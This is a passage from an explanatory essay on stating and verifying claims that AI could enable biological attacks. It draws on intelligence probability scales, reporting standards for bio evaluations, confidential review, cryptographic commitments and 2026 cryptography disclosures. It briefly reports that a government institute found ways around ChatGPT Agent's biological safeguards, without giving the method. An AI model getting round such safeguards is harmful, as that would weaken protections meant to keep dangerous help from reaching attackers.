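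An easier test is to check whether a person's forecasts are consistent with each other. In the 2022 tournament, the median biological-risk expert gave a 3% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill at least a tenth of humanity, compared with 0.8% for the median superforecaster. Yet the experts' median forecast for the number of biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, while the superforecasters expected about 0.15 from states and 0.04 from other groups. The experts thus thought the largest disaster was more likely than the superforecasters did, but expected fewer of the attacks that might lead to it. They may have been thinking of accidents or of later decades, but Williams also raises the possibility that people had not connected their overall estimates with their estimates for each route. Only seven of these experts completed the final survey on catastrophes,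 so the pattern may not hold for the field. Organisers could still ask people to explain such gaps while they are forecasting, before any outcome is known.

### Questions that could help an attacker

The organisers of the 2022 tournament asked participants to write out their reasoning and argue with one another, which usually improves forecasts. But they feared that discussing the questions about pathogens causing a catastrophe or human extinction would produce information hazards, so they moved those questions to separate surveys, where people gave numbers without reasons.

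Publishing the numbers but withholding the written reasons was probably right, because the reasons could help an attacker far more. The experts' median probability of extinction from an engineered pathogen was 1%, and the superforecasters' was 0.01%. This was one of the most important disagreements in the tournament, but outsiders can't tell what caused it without the written reasons.

Public platforms are riskier. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asks each forecaster to explain their reasoning on a question that covers deliberate releases. The question's broad wording limits the danger, since nobody has to name an agent or a method to answer it. A set of narrow questions, one for each agent and each way of using it, would be much worse even if nobody explained their forecasts, because the probabilities alone would rank the options and forecasters would update that ranking every day.

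## Probability words borrowed from intelligence agencies

Forecasters give probabilities as numbers, but most officials and executives who warn the public prefer words such as "could" and "serious". Intelligence analysts also prefer words, but since the 1950s they have developed a compromise called estimative language. It has a fixed list of probability words, each with a numerical range, and a separate set of words for confidence.

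### The "serious possibility" of 1951

In March 1951, American analysts finished an estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states that year "a serious possibility". A few days later, a senior State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the wording, what odds the board had in mind. Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he told the official he personally put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he had taken the phrase to mean something much less likely. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all accepted the same wording, and their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

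Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix this with a chart. They began with 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but decided their evidence could not support such fine distinctions. Their second chart started from the numbers and had only five levels. "Probable", for example, meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take about 5.

Kent wanted analysts to keep "possible" for important events whose odds they could not estimate, and never to put an adjective in front of it. He listed "could", "may" and "might" as synonyms. By this rule, a person who warns that AI "could" enable a biological attack has chosen the right word if they think the evidence doesn't support any estimate of the odds. *AI and biotechnology* (2026), from TAB, the German parliament's technology assessment office, comes close to this use. It refers to "possible biological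 threats", stresses how uncertain future developments are, and recommends continuous monitoring. Kent hoped that "possible" on its own would prompt this kind of planning. He also warned that readers would stop noticing the word if analysts used it for trivial things.

Amodei's warnings of a "substantial risk" in 2023 and a "serious risk of a major attack" in 2026 break Kent's rule. Like "serious possibility", both phrases imply odds without giving them. Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", defended such phrases. They thought that fixed definitions gave language a false precision and that many readers would ignore the definitions anyway. The poets largely won at the time, and Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary.

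### The American and British scales

US intelligence agencies now have a standard scale for probability words. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) usually called ICD 203, gives seven probability ranges and requires analysts to use its terms. Britain's version is the Probability Yardstick, set out in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for British analysts.

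| ICD 203 term | Range | British term | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely, or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
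| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The American and British scales differ in places. An American analyst would call an event with a 40% chance "unlikely", while a British analyst would call it a "realistic possibility". A newspaper reader who didn't know the British scale might take "realistic possibility" to mean 5%.

ICD 203 also sets several standards that critics say warnings about AI do not meet. Analysts should address the timing and nature of an event as well as its likelihood and, where appropriate, identify indicators that would change their judgement. They should explain how a major judgement differs from their previously published one. They must not avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong.

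Both countries separate likelihood, the chance that something will happen, from confidence, which is how well founded that estimate is. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can give a 50% chance of heads with high confidence. Someone who knows nothing about two football teams might also give either one a 50% chance of winning, but with low confidence. ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. For example, "We have low confidence that AI will enable an attack" could mean that an attack is improbable or that the evidence is poor.

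When the companies say they "cannot rule out" dangerous help, they are describing the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of such help. OpenAI could have made the two harder to confuse in 2025 by stating, in separate sentences, how likely it thought ChatGPT Agent was to be able to give a novice meaningful help and how good its tests were.

Even inside the agencies, the separation between likelihood and confidence doesn't work perfectly. According to a research note from the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, agencies disagreed about what confidence levels were based on, and most intelligence products seemed to default to "moderate". The note also argued that the two judgements can't be fully independent. Saying that one country will "almost certainly" invade another, but with low confidence, makes no sense, because poor evidence can't justify near-certainty.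 A company that states its confidence should therefore also give its reasons, since readers learn little from "low" or "moderate" alone.

### What official statements leave out

Three official publications from 2026 show how far governments apply these standards when they write about AI and biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is an expert review, so the standards don't bind it, but the US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment falls under ICD 203.

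That assessment covered the threats the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) considered most serious, mainly over the following year. Denmark's first national assessment of biological threats since 2020 came out in June. *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks* (Sørensen, 2026) describes the Danish assessment's conclusions in English.

| | Likelihood | Confidence | Actor | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
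| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, on AI lowering barriers of expertise | None; the verb is "lower" | None | "More actors" | None |
| US assessment, on new biological threats from biotechnology | None; the verb is "could" | None | State programmes | Mainly the next year, for the assessment as a whole |
| Danish assessment, as Sørensen describes it | None mentioned | None mentioned | Untrained people and competent actors, judged separately | "A while" before chatbots are much use to the untrained |

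The US agencies did use their scale for state weapons programmes. They wrote that China, North Korea and Russia "probably" maintain the ability to produce and use traditional biological agents, which by ICD 203 means a 55–80% chance. But they did not mention AI in their section on weapons of mass destruction, and in their section on AI they mentioned "weapons and systems design" but not biology. Defense One (2026) reported that AI was far more prominent than in the two previous editions, and noted that the 2024 edition had raised the hypothetical development of new chemical weapons. The omission of biology is only slight evidence that the agencies aren't worried, because they offer policymakers further information in classified form.

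The Danish assessment is the most useful of the three on which actors AI helps. According to Sørensen, it found that AI gives limited help to people without a professional background and significant help to competent ones, above all in developing new weapons. A reader can accept one of these findings without the other, but "limited" and "significant" describe how much AI helps, and neither implies a particular probability of an attack.

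In Britain, the head of MI5 said in his October 2026 warning that the outcome he feared had not yet occurred. EconoTimes also reported that MI5 had set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre that year. A speech is not a formal assessment, so he did not have to use the yardstick. The new centre could use it, and the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* provides a public precedent. Officials use the yardstick to score the likelihood of malicious risks in the national risk register over a two-year period, weighing attackers' intent against their capability.

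### Amodei's warning in this form

Amodei's warning of a "serious risk of a major attack" over "a few years" could be rewritten to meet these standards. The probability, dates and casualty figure below are invented, and Amodei has not endorsed them.

- **Likelihood:** It is very unlikely (5–20%) that, between the start of 2027 and the end of 2029, someone with a science degree but no training in biology will kill more than 10,000 people with a transmissible virus, in an attack that would have failed without AI.
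- **Confidence:** We have low confidence in this judgement, because such attempts are extremely rare and nobody has measured how often a complete one succeeds.
- **Indicator:** We would lower the estimate if a large laboratory trial, reporting by the end of 2028, found that the best models raised such people's success rate by less than 5 percentage points over the internet alone.

This version can be scored, and researchers can check the indicator before 2029. It also sounds much less alarming than the original. "Serious risk" and "very unlikely" could both describe a 15% chance, but only the first reflects how bad the attack would be. A 5–20% chance of at least 10,000 deaths is an expected loss of at least 500 to 2,000 lives, which most governments would consider very serious. Kent had to remind his readers that if analysts thought it "unlikely" that Castro would try to shoot down an American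 spy plane, they meant there was about a 25% chance. A company that borrows these words should print the number and the scale of harm next to them, or readers will take "very unlikely" as reassurance.

### Probabilities below the bottom of the scale

The scales work worst for the small probabilities that matter most in this debate. The 2025 expert survey produced median estimates of 0.3% and, with more capable AI, 1.5%. ICD 203 has no word for 0.3%, because its lowest range starts at 1%. The British yardstick calls both figures a "remote chance", so the risk could grow fivefold without changing the wording.

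A longer period helps, as these figures show. They assume that the yearly risk stays constant.

| Yearly chance | Period | Total chance | ICD 203 | British yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1 year | 0.3% | No term | Remote chance |
| 1.5% | 1 year | 1.5% | Remote | Remote chance |
| 0.3% | 10 years | 3% | Remote | Remote chance |
| 1.5% | 10 years | 14% | Very unlikely | Highly unlikely |

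Over ten years, both scales separate the two estimates. But nobody could score a ten-year statement made now until the end of 2036, and a constant risk is a poor assumption when AI models change every few months. The American scale also has no single term that covers Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI's help. That range ran from 0.15%, which is below the bottom of the scale, to 13%, which is "very unlikely".

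Analysts can usually ignore a 0.3% chance that a country will invade its neighbour, but governments preparing for pandemics can't ignore a risk that small. It would be better to give them the figure itself, or to tell them how many times larger the risk has become.

### Whether readers notice the definitions

The poets were right that a definition does little good if readers don't look at it. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark reported a survey from Kent's time that found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions. According to Dhami (2018), later research has also found that different people use the same phrase for different degrees of uncertainty, and that even one person uses it inconsistently.

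Printing the numerical range beside a probability term helps readers interpret it as intended. In a 2019 online experiment, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues gave 924 people statements that used the ICD 203 terms. Without any guide, people's interpretations matched the official ranges about 32% of the time. When the range appeared in brackets after the term, the match rate rose to about 66%. Putting the ranges in a table that people had to click to open, or in a box that appeared under the cursor, made little difference. A company that defines "low" in an appendix should therefore expect most readers to supply their own meaning.

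Dhami cites a study in which Canadian analysts explained why they avoided numerical probabilities. They said the numbers were hard to calculate, might suggest false precision, and could be used by managers to judge analysts' performance, since numbers are easy to test with Brier scores. The first two worries are reasonable when data are scarce, and giving a wide range partly addresses them. The third worry is about being tested, which is why critics ask for numbers. The US Defense Intelligence Agency tried percentages in 1976, along with letters for confidence in the sources, but later dropped the experiment.

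### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

A carefully worded judgement can still be wrong if the evidence behind it is bad. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq was continuing its biological weapons programme, among others. They gave an even chance that the programme included one particular virus. After the invasion in 2003, inspectors found no such programme. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons. Its report traced the biological judgement largely to one Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball. German intelligence had questioned him and passed on his account, and US agencies circulated nearly 100 reports based on it without establishing whether he was reliable.

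The estimate predates today's standards, so it does not show that they fail. The National Intelligence University counts it among the estimates whose confidence language was unexplained and ill-defined. But Curveball's story was false, and a precise definition of "high confidence" would not have changed that. A different part of ICD 203 addresses this failure by requiring analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources and encouraging them to say which sources mattered most.

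Counting reports can overstate the number of independent sources. Suppose four reports each have a 30% chance of being false. If they come from four unconnected people, the chance that all four are false is less than 1%. If they all repeat one man's story, it is 30%. Similarly, in the early debate about AI and biology, several policy papers cited the same student exercise.

A company that expresses high confidence in a judgement based on unpublished tests is asking the public for the same trust that the 2002 estimate required, unless outsiders can review the evidence confidentially. It can still say how many separate tests support its judgement, who ran them, and whether the conclusion would still hold if the most important test were wrong.

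## Checking a dangerous claim without publishing it

Confidential review is one of several ways to check a claim about AI and biological weapons when its details could help an attacker. The methods differ mainly in whom the public has to trust. If a company publishes only the harmless parts of its evidence, the public must either take its word for the rest or trust reviewers who have seen it. Documents sealed with cryptography and trials on harmless organisms require less trust but establish narrower facts.

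### Publishing the harmless parts

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sets out the large AI developers' own approach. It divides information about biological tests into what everyone may see, what only "trusted networks" of officials, researchers and other developers may see, and what should stay with the few people who need it to fix a problem. Five months later, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed a reporting standard with 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, nonprofits and AI companies. STREAM covers question-and-answer tests and similar benchmarks, but not yet trials with human participants.

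| Information about a test | Frontier Model Forum | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Trusted networks only, if fully specified | Public: type of actor, type of misuse and the AI ability of concern |
| Example question | Public, without hazardous details | Public, without hazardous details |
| How testers drew out the model's full abilities | Trusted networks, though many experts wanted it public | Public, except for sensitive details |
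| What the scores mean for risk | Overall risk level public; detailed interpretation for trusted networks | Public, including what result would have changed the conclusion |
| Ways to exploit a particular model | Private until fixed, or for a set time such as 12 months | Company may withhold them if it shows them to a third party |

The two proposals differ most on how much a developer should disclose about what its scores mean. Under the Forum's tiers, the public might learn that a model scored 60% and that its developer considers the risk "medium", but not why 60% is medium. In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues want the developer to state which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether it chose them before the test. In their invented example, a company would raise its risk level if at least three of five things happened, such as a gain of 30 percentage points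 or more for novices. Publishing such a rule seems unlikely to help an attacker, so STREAM's approach is better on this point.

The Forum also lets companies publish more or less depending on the result. Some experts wanted more openness when a company says that a model lacks an ability, because there is less to hide and outsiders need to check the claim. After a model crosses a threshold, the company may publish little more than the overall risk level. This is sensible for security, but it makes warnings harder to check than reassurances. If companies publish details only after good results, readers can also guess that missing details mean a bad result.

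In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who had helped write the STREAM standard, compared it with the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All were published before the standard existed. Of the 23 criteria examined, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question and stating what evidence would have falsified the conclusion. Anthropic had published a threshold for each test but had not said how the results would combine to change its overall judgement.

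One of their examples shows how much a detail that is safe to publish can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of SecureBio's virology troubleshooting test in which the model picks a single correct answer. When SecureBio ran the harder version, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended one, so this was hardly concealment. Still, a sentence warning that the easier format might hide an improvement would have helped readers interpret the scores without helping anyone make a weapon.

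The STREAM criteria of McCaslin and colleagues cover only how a test is reported, so a company could describe a badly designed test in full and still get a perfect score.

### Showing the rest to reviewers

When a detail is too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues let the company give it to an independent third party. The third party then confirms in the company's report that it has seen the detail, and states what it found. Government institutes are the obvious candidates, since some of their staff can see classified information.

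The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have done some of this work. In late 2024, they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They published reports that included results on biology tests, but did not judge whether either model was safe to release. In 2025, the British institute found ways around the biological safeguards on ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI made this unfavourable result public in its own system card, describing it in general terms.

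The public learned less about the nuclear work. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the US nuclear arsenal, began testing Claude models in a classified setting in 2024. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it and the agency had built a filter for dangerous nuclear conversations. The agency supplied a list of warning signs, and Anthropic tested the filter on hundreds of artificial conversations. The filter caught about 95% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. The public got these figures, but not the warning signs or the results of the classified tests. A government specialist who thought Anthropic had misread those tests could hardly have explained why in public, because the explanation would also have been classified.

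A panel with access to secrets can sometimes disagree in public. In December 2011, the US government's advisory board on biosecurity recommended that two papers on altering a bird flu virus leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The following March, after seeing revised versions, the board reversed its recommendation and made its votes public. The vote on the more disputed paper was 12 to 6, so outsiders who couldn't see the secret evidence still knew that a third of the voters had found it unpersuasive. One member also complained in a letter, which soon leaked, that the meeting had been arranged to favour publication.

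*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from RAND's Meselson Center, cites complaints that official review was slow and opaque and reached only a small share of the relevant research. The board was meant to advise on difficult cases, but officials rarely consulted it, and it stopped giving such advice after the 2012 dispute. The paper proposes that each institution run its own process instead. Researchers would rate the probability and impact of misuse on five-point scales at the start and end of a project, and an independent review body would check their ratings. This could be faster than using a national board, but the paper concedes that it relies heavily on self-regulation, which can fall short.

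### Testing on something harmless

Researchers can avoid much of the secrecy by studying a task that isn't dangerous. If untrained people try to grow a harmless organism with and without a model's help, the team can publish the instructions, the scoring and every result, and another laboratory can repeat the trial. The Forum recommends keeping the detailed methods of uplift trials within trusted networks or entirely private. That is reasonable for a trial in which people plan an attack, but unnecessary for most of a harmless one.

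Outsiders still have to trust somebody's judgement that the harmless task is about as hard as the dangerous one. Publishing a full justification might reveal which step of weapon-making is hardest. Instead, a small panel with security clearances could choose the task in private before the trial and publish only the task and the panel's votes.

A poor match between the harmless task and the real one distorts some results more than others. Suppose 30% of people with a model complete the harmless task, compared with 10% of those without one, and both groups would succeed a third as often at the real task. The model would still triple the success rate, but the gain would shrink from 20 percentage points to less than 7. Someone who used the trial to estimate the number of capable attackers would get a figure three times too high. The panel should also say how much the two tasks might differ.

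### Sealing a claim and opening it later

A sealed commitment lets someone prove that they made a claim by a certain date without revealing it at the time. Scientists once did this with anagrams. Robert Hooke published his law of springs as a jumble of letters in 1676 and gave the solution two years later. The modern version has five steps:

1. The claimant writes out the whole claim, including the dangerous details, the predicted result, the probability and the deadline.
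2. The claimant adds a long string of random characters to the file.
3. A public function such as SHA-256 turns the file into a fingerprint of 64 characters. Changing a single comma produces a completely different fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the fingerprint or to make two files with the same one.
4. The claimant publishes the fingerprint in several dated places that someone else controls, such as newspapers and public archives.
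5. On an agreed date, the claimant gives the file to reviewers, who run the same function and compare the fingerprints.

The random characters prevent guessing. Without them, if the only secret were which of 50 agents a warning referred to, anyone could fingerprint all 50 versions of the sentence and see which one matched. The claimant can also seal each part of the claim separately, and later reveal the probability and the deadline to everyone while naming the agent only to reviewers.

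A match between a file and its published fingerprint proves that the file existed when the fingerprint appeared and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the claim in the file is true or clear enough to test. A claim as vague as "AI could enable an attack" would still be untestable if the file were opened five years later.

People can also cheat by sealing many conflicting predictions. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers. Someone could seal each set in its own file, wait for the outcomes, and open only the file whose answers all proved correct. The claimant therefore has to announce how many files there are and agree to open every one.

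Sealing would have helped in two cases where outsiders now have to rely on a company's word. In 2023, Amodei told senators that AI might soon fill in the missing steps in causing biological harm, but withheld the list of steps. If Anthropic had sealed that list, reviewers could now count the steps that current models can fill in, knowing that nobody had changed the list. In 2026, OpenAI published the biological thresholds for GPT-6 Astra together with the model's scores. Publishing a fingerprint of the thresholds before the tests would have shown that they were set before the scores were known.

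### Two cryptography findings in late 2026

Cryptographers also have to decide how to announce discoveries that could help attackers, and two such cases came within days of each other in late 2026.

On November 16, Anthropic privately gave several cryptographers its results on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic published the results two weeks later. The same day, the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the new attack on current US standards would need vastly more computation than earlier attacks, and that those attacks were already far beyond practical reach. Because the results were public, any cryptographer could check this conclusion.

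The second discovery is still secret. On December 2, the US National Security Agency warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. It gave no details, so readers couldn't tell whether it meant the lattice results. Martin (2026) reported the answer a day later in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said this was a different discovery, about other algorithms, and called it "new" and "valid". His agency had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels, and he would not name the algorithms.

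On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets. Part of the confusion was avoidable, since Whitehouse distinguished the two discoveries by saying only that one concerned algorithms now in use, which is about as specific as naming a class of biological agent.

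His confirmation is good evidence that the weaknesses are real, because his agency has the expertise to check such a claim. But in the remarks Martin reported, he did not say whether its staff had repeated the work or relied on the NSA. If they relied on the NSA, the two governments count as only one source, like the many American reports based on Curveball. The companies' behaviour is further evidence. Both moved the replacement of their own vulnerable systems forward by several years, to the first half of 2027, and they would be unlikely to spend that money if they doubted the findings.

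The companies could have made their announcement easier to check later by including cryptographic hashes of their technical papers. When the details come out, readers could then confirm that the companies had not changed their claims since the announcement. The new weaknesses probably don't threaten such hashes, because Anthropic and OpenAI said that the findings do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which use the same kinds of hash function.

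### Why mathematics is easier to confirm

A reviewer can often test a mathematical discovery without seeing how it works. Suppose someone claims to have a fast way to find the two primes whose product is a given large number. The reviewer secretly picks two primes, multiplies them and hands over only the product. Finding that 3,233 is 53 × 61 takes some searching, but checking it takes one multiplication. If the numbers are hundreds of digits long and the claimant keeps returning the right primes, the reviewer can be sure the method works. Anthropic and OpenAI have not said whether their findings concern factoring.

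Such a test harms nobody, and a second reviewer can repeat it the same afternoon. Its result also doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. A forecast that AI will enable a biological attack by 2030, by contrast, depends on people who may not yet have thought of attacking anyone, so even the best reviewers with access to every secret document could judge only whether the forecast was reasonable.

Even in mathematics, reviewers can confirm a result more easily than its consequences. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, pointed out that a formally verified proof does not necessarily establish the security implications attributed to it. Whitehouse said that the discovery was valid, which is a mathematical claim, and that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, which is a forecast that no proof can confirm. Reviewers of a biological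 claim can likewise confirm that a model gave correct answers or that a trial had the reported result, but they can only estimate whether anyone will use the model to attack.

Google tried to remove the need for reviewers when it announced, in March 2026, a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break a common kind of encryption. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that the company used a zero-knowledge proof so that others could verify the claim without getting "a roadmap for bad actors". In a simple proof of this kind, the claimant answers a series of random challenges that only someone with the solution could keep passing. If someone without it has an even chance of passing each challenge, their chance of passing 20 in a row is less than one in a million.

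Outsiders still had to trust Google's software, and it had bugs. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security firm used these bugs to produce a proof that seemed to beat Google's result on every measure. According to Bischoff, in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, the flawed system would even certify a version that used no operations of an essential type, which was obviously impossible. Google fixed the code, and its scientific claims still held. But Bischoff reports that the method stayed secret for only a few days. Once Google had announced that a better method existed, other researchers knew it was worth looking for one.

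A zero-knowledge proof works for any claim that a computer can check. In principle, an AI company could use one to show that a model's answers earned 40% on a sealed biology test, without revealing the questions. The proof could not show that the questions measured anything dangerous.

### Who chooses the reviewers

An endorsement means little if the reviewers would have endorsed almost anything. Suppose half of a company's claims are sound. If its reviewers approve 95% of the sound claims and 90% of the unsound ones, their approval raises the chance that a claim is sound only from 50% to 51%. If they approve 20% of the unsound ones instead, their approval raises it to 83%. The public can't tell a lenient panel from a strict one unless it learns how often each rejects claims.

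Reviewers have several reasons to agree with a developer's claim. Government institutes have tested many models under voluntary agreements, so they could lose access to the next model if they write a harsh report. Private evaluators may hope for another contract. A government may also have its own interest in the outcome. The NSA protects American networks but also breaks other countries' codes, so it may have reasons for secrecy beyond public safety. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the US government closely about what to disclose and when. That was responsible, but it means the government helped decide how much evidence outsiders would have to judge its own warning.

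The Cryptography Incident Review Group is a better model in some ways. It lists 21 members by name, nearly all from universities, who serve in a personal capacity and publish their own statements. But Anthropic chose which cryptographers saw its results early, and those cryptographers had the results for two weeks before publication. The group also could not prevent rumours. Knodel recounts that its new website promised a statement, and people took the group's existence as a sign of catastrophe.

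A larger panel is more likely to include a dissenter, but also more likely to include someone who leaks. If each member has an independent 1% chance of leaking a secret, the chance of a leak is 3% for a panel of three and 19% for a panel of 21. For the most dangerous biological details, a small panel is probably better despite its narrower range of views, provided the company doesn't pick all its members.

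A company and its reviewers could settle the other terms before anyone sees the evidence. The reviewers would publish, on a fixed date, what they had examined, how long they had, how they voted and why any of them disagreed. A security officer could remove hazardous details, but the company could not edit the text. For example, reporting that two of the nine reviewers thought the tests were too easy to support the conclusion would inform the public without helping an attacker.
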